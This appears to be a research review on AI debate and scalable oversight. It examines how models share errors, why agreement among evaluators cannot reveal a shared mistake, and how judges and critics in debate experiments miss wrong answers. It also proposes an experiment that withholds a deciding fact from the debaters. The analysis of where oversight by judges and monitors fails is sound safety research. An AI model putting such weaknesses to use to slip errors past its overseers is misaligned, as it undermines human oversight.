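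The rate at which all the models get a question wrong limits any method that chooses among their answers. If a judge must pick one of the debaters' answers, the verdict can't be right when every debater is wrong. In mathematics, the models may have had all the information and failed to work out the answer, so these failures aren't necessarily shared knowledge gaps, but the same limit applies.

Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model knows how to answer. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, since 20 models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong only 0.3% of the time. A model that guesses correctly still lacks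 the relevant fact and would struggle to defend its answer in a debate.

### Do models from different families fail differently?

One way to try to avoid shared errors is to choose debaters from different model families, meaning series from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. Each model judged the claims separately, so the results don't include errors that spread through conversation.

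The researchers trained two kinds of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

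The rise seems to come from two families that each supplied only one model. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement measured with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs, while the mass-mean result still showed a gain of about one percentage point. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

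In Chen's data, too, the average error correlation was only slightly lower across model families than within them: 0.46 against 0.53 on a mix of easier tests, and 0.38 against 0.40 on a harder one. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Developers who want debaters that make different mistakes should therefore test particular pairs on questions like the ones the models will debate.

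### Shared difficulty or shared blind spots?

Models may fail on the same questions because they learned from similar text in similar ways, or because some questions are harder for all models. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to difficulty, partly because they define difficulty differently.

Goel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of models that got it wrong, and calculated CAPA separately at each level of difficulty. CAPA stayed about the same, rising slightly on the hardest questions. This is evidence that more accurate models don't look more alike merely because they can solve harder questions. It leaves open how much of the overlap found at every level of accuracy is due to difficulty.

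Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about the right answer. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Difficulty explained 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the questions into finer difficulty levels.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached a very different conclusion in a working paper from August. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between two models was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. The adjustment uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

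1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Zinner estimated all three from the models' answers. The remaining correlation shows whether two models fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would predict.

This method counts a question as difficult whenever most models get it wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose a medical test includes 50 questions about a study that appeared after every model finished training. Doctors who have read the study would find these questions easy, so if difficulty were measured from their answers, the models' shared failure would be obvious. Zinner's analysis would instead rank the questions among the hardest, and its adjustment for difficulty would hide the shared failure. Zinner cautions that a small remaining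 correlation doesn't prove independence or explain why models fail.

Shared knowledge gaps could therefore still be common despite Zinner's result. The result suggests that once we know how hard a question is for models in general, we learn little more from knowing which two models are debating it. If that is right, replacing one debater with another of similar ability will seldom supply a missing fact, which is consistent with the small benefit of mixing model families.

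The working paper deserves less weight than the other studies because only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough answers in common to compare, and others can't repeat the full analysis from the published data. In a second test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive correlation of 0.068 between models from different families. Difficulty in Zinner's sense may well account for most shared failures, but the evidence doesn't rule out other blind spots shared by particular models.

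### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

All these measurements rely on an answer key, which a judge in a real debate doesn't have. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can detect a shared error from the models' scores without outside information or further assumptions. If nine models all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all nine models may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which is true.

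Averaging the scores doesn't help. If each of J models makes an error that combines a shared part with an independent part of its own, the variance of the average error is

shared variance + individual variance / J

Adding models shrinks only the individual part of the average's error, and disagreement between the models also depends only on that part. Nine models can therefore agree closely and still share a large error. If the shared error is small, their average may be very accurate even when they disagree a lot.

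An outside grade can reveal the shared error, but the grader can also be wrong. If an expert underrates an answer by 3 points, all nine models will appear to overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent, and they recommend measures that work in different ways. A second expert may not be enough, because experts in the same field often rely on the same literature.

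Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Each time a model was given a question, it answered 50 times. Models that gave consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weak. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions for every tester, even though the testers wrote their own prompts. Asking it again would rarely have produced a different answer to those questions.

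### Using contradictions to find shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Their method assumes that exactly one claim in a pair is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and an observer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

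The consistency floor is the rate at which two models both accept both claims in a pair, one true and one false. The true rate of false agreement can't be lower, because both models accept the false claim in each of these cases. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%, while the rate of false agreement is 10%.

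In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A model that flips a pair is still consistent, so its answers look the same as those of a model that is right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the unlabelled answers can raise the lower bound without an assumption about which claims are true.

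The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on how researchers read the models' verdicts. When the models answered yes or no directly, the floor detected 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, it was 5% to 77%, because the training made the verdicts more consistent, so more of the errors were flips.

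A shared false belief is likely to produce a flip. If Alice and Bob both believe that a drug is safe with a certain food, they will accept the claim that the combination is safe and reject the claim that it is harmful. Neither contradicts itself, so the floor stays at zero. The method is therefore better at finding careless answers than firmly held false beliefs. It also requires pairs of claims that can't both be true, because otherwise two models could correctly accept both and appear to share an error.

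### Training a detector

The lower bound shows that models share some errors, but most of their other shared errors look like ordinary agreement. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to find likely false agreements among the claims that two models accept. It uses both models' activations to rank the claims for a person to review.

They scored each method by how often it ranks a false agreement above a correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compared the detector with the margin score, a simpler method that flags a claim when at least one of the two probes places it close to that probe's boundary between true and false. The margin score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

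| Method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Margin score | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector works fairly well on the kind of claims it learned from, but much of its advantage disappears on a new dataset. In 67 of 428 tests with mass-mean probes, the transferred detector did worse than chance, and in the worst case its ranking was almost backwards. On the dataset of popular misconceptions, which comes closest to testing for shared false beliefs, 40% of the claims it ranked highest were false agreements, compared with 36% expected in a random selection.

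A detector that used only the more informative model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ranking the claims with the models' logistic truth probes worked best on familiar data, scoring 0.90 on claims that the mass-mean probes had accepted. Those probes were trained on claims labelled true or false, so someone had to know the answers first.

The margin score is the more practical choice when nobody has labels for the new subject. A person reviewing the tenth of claims it ranked most doubtful found that 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all claims that both models accepted. But the score depends on at least one model being unsure. If both debaters are certain of the same false claim, the score will rank that claim among the least doubtful.

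## What experiments with a judge show

Shared errors were measured in models that answered separately, while experiments on judged debate add an opponent and a judge. The results of these experiments depend heavily on who could find the right answer. In the first experiments on text, both debaters could read the right answer in a document that the judge couldn't see. In later ones, the debaters could work it out from the question, or the experimenters supplied it and told one debater to defend it. None of these experiments withheld the deciding fact from both debaters.

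### A hidden text that both debaters can read

Michael and colleagues found that judges in debates over science fiction stories chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. Judges had seen only 3.5% of the story on average by the end of a debate, so the choice of quotations mattered a great deal.

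An opponent helped the judge mainly by pointing out what the other side had left out. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 quoted much less of the story and often repeated quotations.

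*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a clear advantage for debate, using a similar design and a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. Two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, again with verified quotations.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time. When debaters wrote several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This suggests that extra persuasiveness helped the truthful debater more than its opponent.

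Both studies used only questions that every test reader had answered correctly with unlimited time to read the story. This was a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it also meant that a careful debater could always find the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. In the GPT-4-Turbo debates, too, the most common cause of human judges' errors was weak arguments and poorly chosen quotations from the honest side. The judge in such a debate lacks the evidence, just as if neither debater had it, but a better debater could have supplied it.

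Michael and colleagues describe access to a source text as a limited kind of expertise, and say they haven't shown that debate can extract everything the debaters know. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* limits its findings to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The paper also notes that a model can't easily cite what it learned in training.

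### The same information for everyone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of two-option questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 playing both debaters and four models taking turns as judge. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

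When judges couldn't see the article, three of the four were more accurate with debate than alone. But all four did better reading the article than relying on debate.

Debate's advantage mostly disappeared when no article was hidden from the judge. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse than when it answered alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the image questions, debate made no clear difference.

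Debate still beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that their judges were poorly prepared, since language models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates.

These results suggest that much of debate's early success came from debaters telling the judge facts that the judge lacked. Debaters without access to the article cannot do this.

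### A critic who is better than the judge

With 2026 models, debate can help even when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one debater, the proposer, gave a solution to a problem, and the other, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A solution was right if it passed hidden tests or matched a hidden grid, and the judge had to say whether it was right.

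Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. There are two labels, "right" and "wrong", and each gets its own score:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (all uses of the label + all answers that deserve it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero. If the judge instead approves 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 85% and macro-F1 to 0.81.

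The table compares debate with consultancy in the five pairings. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The checking column covers a reviewed sample of debates with correct verdicts, and the last column is derived from the published error rates.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself | Wrong answers the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
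| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 98% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 91% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 53% | 37% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they treat the lower figure as the safer estimate. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

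The results split according to how much better the critic was than the judge. In the first pairing, Qwen3.5-122B's verdicts as critic scored about 0.86, while the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer and 0.83 after a debate. In the last two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had little to add.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the examples in the task and approved a faulty program. When the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, the judge tried three nodes with a total below that minimum and saw the program fail. On another task, a critic warned gpt-oss-20B that a program would fail when n was zero. The judge replied incorrectly that the program handled zero separately, and approved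 it with 99% confidence.

A stronger judge reduced debate's advantage over consultancy. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. The new judge was the same model as the critic, so it may have missed the same errors.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who read only that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. If neither of two untrained debaters mentions a fact at the start, more rounds seem unlikely to reveal it.

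### When both debaters accept a wrong answer

In these experiments, the proposer was wrong on 26% to 40% of the problems, depending on the pairing. The critic accepted 22% to 53% of those wrong answers, so the judge often read a debate in which neither debater objected to the wrong answer.

Judges don't seem to have made up for what critics missed. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers about as often as the critic did. With the Gemini models, each accepted a wrong answer on 8.3% of all the puzzles. With the Claude models, the judge did so on 18.5% and the critic on 20.2%. With the larger Qwen models, the figures were 8.7% for the judge and 7.2% for the critic. We would expect these totals if the judge caught roughly what the critic caught, though they don't prove that the two were wrong about the same puzzles.

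Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus to review the transcripts and found that when a critic accepted a wrong answer, it had nearly always adopted the proposer's way of seeing the problem. For instance, it would test the proposer's rule on the proposer's own examples instead of looking for a different rule. No person checked these reviews, so the exact rates are uncertain. The critic also read the solution before responding, so it may have picked up some mistakes it wouldn't have made alone.

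In a trial on mathematics problems, which the researchers left out of their main results, a proposer had to find how many candies a teacher would need for 25 students. It interpreted one phrase to mean that any division of the students was possible, and added the numbers from 0 to 24 to get 300. The critic checked the arithmetic, called the derivation sound and agreed. The sum was correct, but the official answer is different, and neither debater questioned the interpretation behind the sum.

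Telling the judge to be more suspicious of agreement may not solve the problem. On one programming task, the proposer's code was correct and the critic rightly approved it, but the judge rejected it over a supposed bug that the line just above prevented. The judge's instructions had called for independent verification and warned about the proposer's bias, and Elasky and colleagues think this may have encouraged the judge to invent a fault.

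These cases show what a judge does when both debaters accept the same error, but neither debater was missing a fact. The puzzles and programming tasks contained everything needed to solve them, so a better or more patient critic could have found the mistake.

### People judging little-known facts

Factual knowledge mattered more in the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies, because the debaters had no document to quote and relied on what they had learned in training. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 narrow subjects. One subject was the safety of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. The researchers recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, each person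 chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again.

Of the 92 people in that version, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it after. More than four in ten still chose the false statement after the debate, even though one side had defended the truth. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the debate group had started lower and so had more room to improve.

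Language models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though that change could be due to chance. Many of these judges started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, so the debaters had little to add.

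The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, which fits the earlier results with hidden texts. It also means a good result depends on the debaters having that information, but the main results don't separate the subjects Claude Opus 4.5 knew well from any it didn't. Experts also didn't check the 200 statements, so the answer key may contain some errors.

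### How assigned answers conceal a shared gap

In most of these experiments, the researchers supply one true and one false answer and assign a debater to each. The judge can then choose the true answer even if neither debater would have thought of it.

A made-up example shows how much accuracy could depend on whether debaters are assigned opposing answers or propose their own. Suppose two debaters know the answers to 80 of 100 questions and share a false belief about the other 20. With assigned answers, the judge picks the right side in 90% of debates about the first 80, which gives 72 correct verdicts. On the other 20, one debater has to defend a truth that it doesn't believe. A judge who guesses will still be right about 10 times, so accuracy is about 82%. If the debaters propose their own answers, both give the same wrong one on those 20 questions, so a judge who has to pick one of their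 answers is wrong every time and accuracy falls to 72%.

Assigning sides is easy for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug is safe with a certain food, because nobody needs to know the answer. Being told to argue that the combination is dangerous might even lead Bob to recall that the food blocks an enzyme. But if the question is which foods a patient should avoid, somebody has to think of grapefruit juice before a debater can defend that answer.

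The experiment with human judges added a rule requiring each debater to argue in line with a general position on the topic. The researchers expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise express the same view in different words. The rule would also hide a false belief shared by the debaters, because the one assigned the true position had to defend it whatever it believed.

Kenton and colleagues also tested what they call open debate, in which the first debater argued for the answer the model preferred rather than an assigned one, and its opponent argued for the other answer. The model's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. When it was wrong, judges noticed the error much more often in open debate than in consultancies where the consultant also chose its answer.

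This shows the value of an opponent who defends the truth, but the experiment guaranteed one. There were only two options, so whenever the first debater was wrong, the second had to argue for the right answer. Both debaters were the same model, so if the second had been free to choose, it would probably have picked the same wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debates in which both sides can argue for the same answer.

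In the design used by Elasky and colleagues, the critic is free to agree. If the researchers had ordered every critic to object, the results would not have shown the mistakes that critics accepted. But a critic who objects may still not know the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that pointing out mistakes appears much easier to learn than convincing the judge of the true solution. A judge may therefore learn that an answer is wrong without learning the correct one.

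### The missing experiment

A direct test would withhold one fact from every debater, keep it for scoring, and see how the verdict changes. This would need only a small change to the hidden-text design. Researchers could write new stories in which a single sentence decides the answer to a question, then delete that sentence from the debaters' copies.

| What the debaters read | What they have |
|---|---|
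| Both copies contain the sentence | The relevant fact |
| Only one copy contains it | Private knowledge |
| Neither copy contains it | A shared knowledge gap |
| Both copies contain a false version | A shared false belief |

The stories have to be new because a model may remember an old one. Michael and colleagues warn that GPT-4 had probably seen their stories in training, so it might still know a fact even if the sentence stating it were cut from its copy. They also left out questions that a single quotation could settle, which this experiment would need.

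Before each debate, the researchers should ask the debaters the question several times to check that the fact is missing. If the debaters keep answering correctly, they can infer the fact from the rest of the story. The tool that marks quotations as genuine should use the debaters' edited copy, because with the original it would flag the false sentence and give the judge outside information.

Half of the debates should use assigned answers, and half should let the debaters write their own. Comparing the two would show how much assigning answers inflates accuracy. Debaters should also be allowed to say that the story doesn't settle the question, and judges to say that they can't tell.

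The researchers would then compare three results.

- **Verdicts.** If neither debater has the fact, the information ceiling predicts that the debate can't help the judge beyond what the rest of the story reveals. With assigned answers, some verdicts will still be right by luck.
- **Confidence.** This is harder to predict. In earlier experiments, confident judges were right more often. For example, human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* were right 94% of the time. But those debaters had the text. If judges are just as confident when the deciding sentence is missing, their confidence can't warn anyone about a gap.
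- **Admissions of ignorance.** Debaters might notice that a sentence is missing and say so. They have much less reason to doubt a false sentence, so a large difference between these two conditions would show how far admitting ignorance can protect a judge.

About 80 debates in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% rate of admissions from a 40% rate. Four conditions, each with two ways of choosing answers, make eight groups, or 640 debates. The most expensive debates in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues cost about $1.55 each, not counting the initial answers, so the whole test might cost around $1,000 with language models as judges.

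Kenton and colleagues tested a situation similar to one where every debater lacks the relevant fact. They ran debates on the same set of difficult science questions twice, once giving the debaters an article that explained the answer and once giving no one an article. But the debaters may have known some of the answers without the article, and one of the two options was always true.

Elasky and colleagues also found a related case by accident while checking a collection of programming tasks for errors. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and the last. For January 1 to 10, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved. The test expected nine, though nothing in the task's description suggested that. The debaters' interpretation was reasonable and the test was at fault, so an experiment on missing facts also needs an answer key that people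 have checked carefully.

Removing a sentence from a story may leave an abrupt jump that a reader notices, but there is no such clue when a model lacks a study published after its training ended. A second version of the experiment could therefore use real discoveries made after both debaters' training data ended, with no search tools allowed. Researchers would have less control over what the debaters could infer, but the gaps would be like those that models have in ordinary use.

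## Why models that discuss a question settle on shared errors

In the experiments with a judge, critics often accepted a wrong answer after reading the other debater's solution. Researchers have studied this kind of influence most closely in group discussion.

Each model first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question again, along with the answers from the previous round and instructions to use them as advice. The discussion ends after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as the models agree, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Unlike a debater, a model in a discussion gains nothing by proving another wrong.

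This difference limits what group discussion can teach us about debate. Debaters who have to defend opposite answers can't converge, so convergence rates from discussions don't apply to them. A discussion that is no more accurate than a vote also isn't evidence against debate, because debate is meant to give a weaker judge arguments to check, and a vote provides none. But in both discussion and debate, reading one model's answer can change another's. This affects a critic who is free to agree with the first debater, and an AI judge who sees two debaters agree.

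### How repeated answers can outweigh the question

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) uses latent concepts, the underlying ideas that texts express, to explain why models converge. A model infers which concept probably lies behind a question and then writes an answer that fits that concept. For instance, if the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in *Saving Private Ryan*, the concept is the scene where the letter appears.

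Estornell and Liu assume that once a model has inferred a concept, neither the question nor the other answers have any further effect on what it writes. The probability that it writes the answer z in the next round is then

P(z | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ Σ_θ P(z | θ) × P(x | θ) × P(θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

x is the question, z₁ to zₙ are the answers from the previous round, ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over all the concepts. The first three factors determine how the model would answer alone. The remaining factors, one for each answer the model has just read, shift weight towards the concepts that fit those answers.

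Suppose Alice is weighing whether the drug is harmless or dangerous with the food, and initially favours danger by 4 to 1. Five other models then answer "safe", and she thinks each answer is twice as likely if the combination is harmless. Together, the answers multiply the odds that it is harmless by 2⁵, or 32, so she now favours "harmless" by 8 to 1. That would be reasonable if the five models had reached their answers independently. If they are copies repeating what they learned from one textbook, their answers together provide about as much evidence as one, and Alice should still favour danger by 2 to 1.

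Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, every concept except the one that best fits those answers loses weight exponentially. In the limit, the question no longer affects what the model writes. They also prove that a large group of identical models almost never changes its answer. The models infer the same concept, write answers that express it, and then treat those answers as further evidence for it.

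They define a misconception in the same terms. Let θ* be the true concept and θ′ a false one. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that θ* generates, it finds θ′ the better explanation:

P[P(x | θ′) > P(x | θ*)] > 1/2

When more of the models share a misconception, the group's final answers are less accurate on average. Adding models is unlikely to help, because the new ones have probably learned the same error from similar training text.

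Some of these theorems describe the limit of a very large group, while real discussions often involve three to six models. Estornell and Liu tested the effect on a smaller scale by showing models 11 answers and varying how many of them gave a target answer. The models became more likely to repeat the target as its share grew. The target was chosen at random, so its correctness can't explain the effect.

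Discussion still usually did better than one model alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 63% after discussion, compared with 61% for a single copy. The score rose to 69% when, between rounds, Estornell and Liu kept answers that differed from one another, kept those that seemed most relevant to the question, and had a model list and correct the misconceptions in each answer.

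They prove that each change helps under their assumptions, but two of the changes could fail when the models share a false belief. If all the models think that belief best explains the question, an answer that repeats it looks relevant, and the model checking for misconceptions finds nothing to correct. With six copies of Llama-3, the score on TruthfulQA was 55% with or without the changes.

### Why discussion alone may not improve beliefs

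*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a different theory, in which discussion makes individual models neither better nor worse on average. We can picture a model's belief as an urn containing white marbles for the right answer and black marbles for the wrong one. To answer, the model draws a marble at random and puts it back. After each round, it adds one marble of the matching colour for every answer the group gave, including its own.

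Suppose three identical models each start with an urn holding three white marbles for the right answer and two black ones for a wrong answer, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, every urn holds eight marbles.

| Right answers in the round | Probability | White marbles afterwards | Belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 of 8 | 50% |
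| 2 | 43.2% | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The average belief, weighted by these probabilities, is still exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that the same holds in every later round. This makes the process a martingale, in which the expected next value always equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

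In this example, the models' average accuracy stays the same after discussion, but their errors become less independent. All three are wrong together 6.4% of the time before the discussion and 7.8% after one round, because the same answers have now influenced all of them. The majority vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 64.8% to 64.2%.

Choi and colleagues prove that if models answer independently and the right answer is the most likely one, a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The right answer can win even if each model gives it less than half the time, as long as every wrong answer is even less likely. This is why most of the gain in accuracy in their theory comes from voting.

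When models share a false belief, voting lowers their accuracy instead of raising it. If there are two options and each of three models is right only 30% of the time, their majority vote is right 21.6% of the time, and a larger group does worse. Discussion doesn't help, because the average belief in the right answer stays at 30%.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with discussion on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model that all read one another's answers.

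| Average accuracy | One model | Vote, no discussion | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The scoring method could also reverse the comparison between discussion and voting. On a set of school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an earlier study's method of extracting answers from the models' text. When the models had to mark their final answers clearly, discussion scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the earlier evidence for discussion may therefore reflect errors in extracting the answers.

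The martingale theorem requires each model's belief to equal the average belief of the models it reads. This holds for identical models that all read one another, but it can fail if, for example, three models are arranged in a line and the outer two read only the middle one. When different models all read one another, the group's combined belief is still a martingale if their beliefs are equally firm.

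In practice, discussion can make models less accurate. Individual models' average accuracy stayed nearly level over five rounds in most of the tests, but for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the Qwen models averaged 54% in the first round of discussion, although one model working alone scored 81%.

### When criticism moves a group towards the truth

In the urn theory, a model adds one marble for each answer, however good the argument behind it. To test what would happen if discussion favoured the truth, Choi and colleagues prevented any model that reached the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary discussion.

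Favouring the right answer requires knowing it in advance, so an alternative is to favour the majority's answer. Two versions of this alternative raised Qwen2.5-7B's average after two rounds of discussion to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% for a vote with no discussion.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the urn theory to models that judge the arguments for themselves. After reading the others' answers, each model also adds marbles according to its own critique. If p is its current belief in the right answer, its expected belief after the round is

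p + δ / (marbles in the urn after the round)

Here δ is the expected number of white marbles from the critique, minus the number expected if the critique only repeated the model's current belief.

Suppose the critique in the earlier example adds two marbles. If on average 1.2 of them are white, matching the model's 60% belief, δ is zero and the expected belief stays at 60%. If on average 1.6 are white, δ is 0.4. The urn holds 10 marbles after the round, so the expected belief rises from 60% to 64%.

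Liu and colleagues concentrate on critique that favours the truth, but the formula also covers critique that favours the wrong answer. If the critique adds only 0.4 white marbles on average, δ is −0.8 and the expected belief falls to 52%. This could happen when models share a false belief. If they are sure the drug is safe, they may find faults in a correct argument that it is dangerous and overlook the faults in arguments that it is safe.

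Even good critique has diminishing returns, because each new contribution matters less as earlier ones accumulate. If the critique's advantage stays fixed, the theoretically guaranteed gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the models' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks early in a discussion and then declines.

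They also trained models to criticise better. A model produced several solutions to a mathematics problem, read two of them, and earned a reward if its next answer was correct. After this training, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7% accuracy on four mathematics tests when they voted on their first answers, and 61.6% after discussion. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.6% after discussion. In these problems, a model can check each step of an argument without outside facts.

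### How agreement forms in real discussions

A model in a discussion may change its answer because it reads other answers or because it has more time to reconsider its own. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two effects by comparing discussion with reflection, in which each model reconsiders its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others'. They tested three copies of a model at a time on questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety.

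| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from discussion, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Increase in unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Unanimous groups that kept the majority answer from an initial 2–1 split | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Unanimous errors rose in all three models, and the urn example shows how this can happen even when average accuracy barely changes. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after the models discuss a question than after they reflect on it separately.

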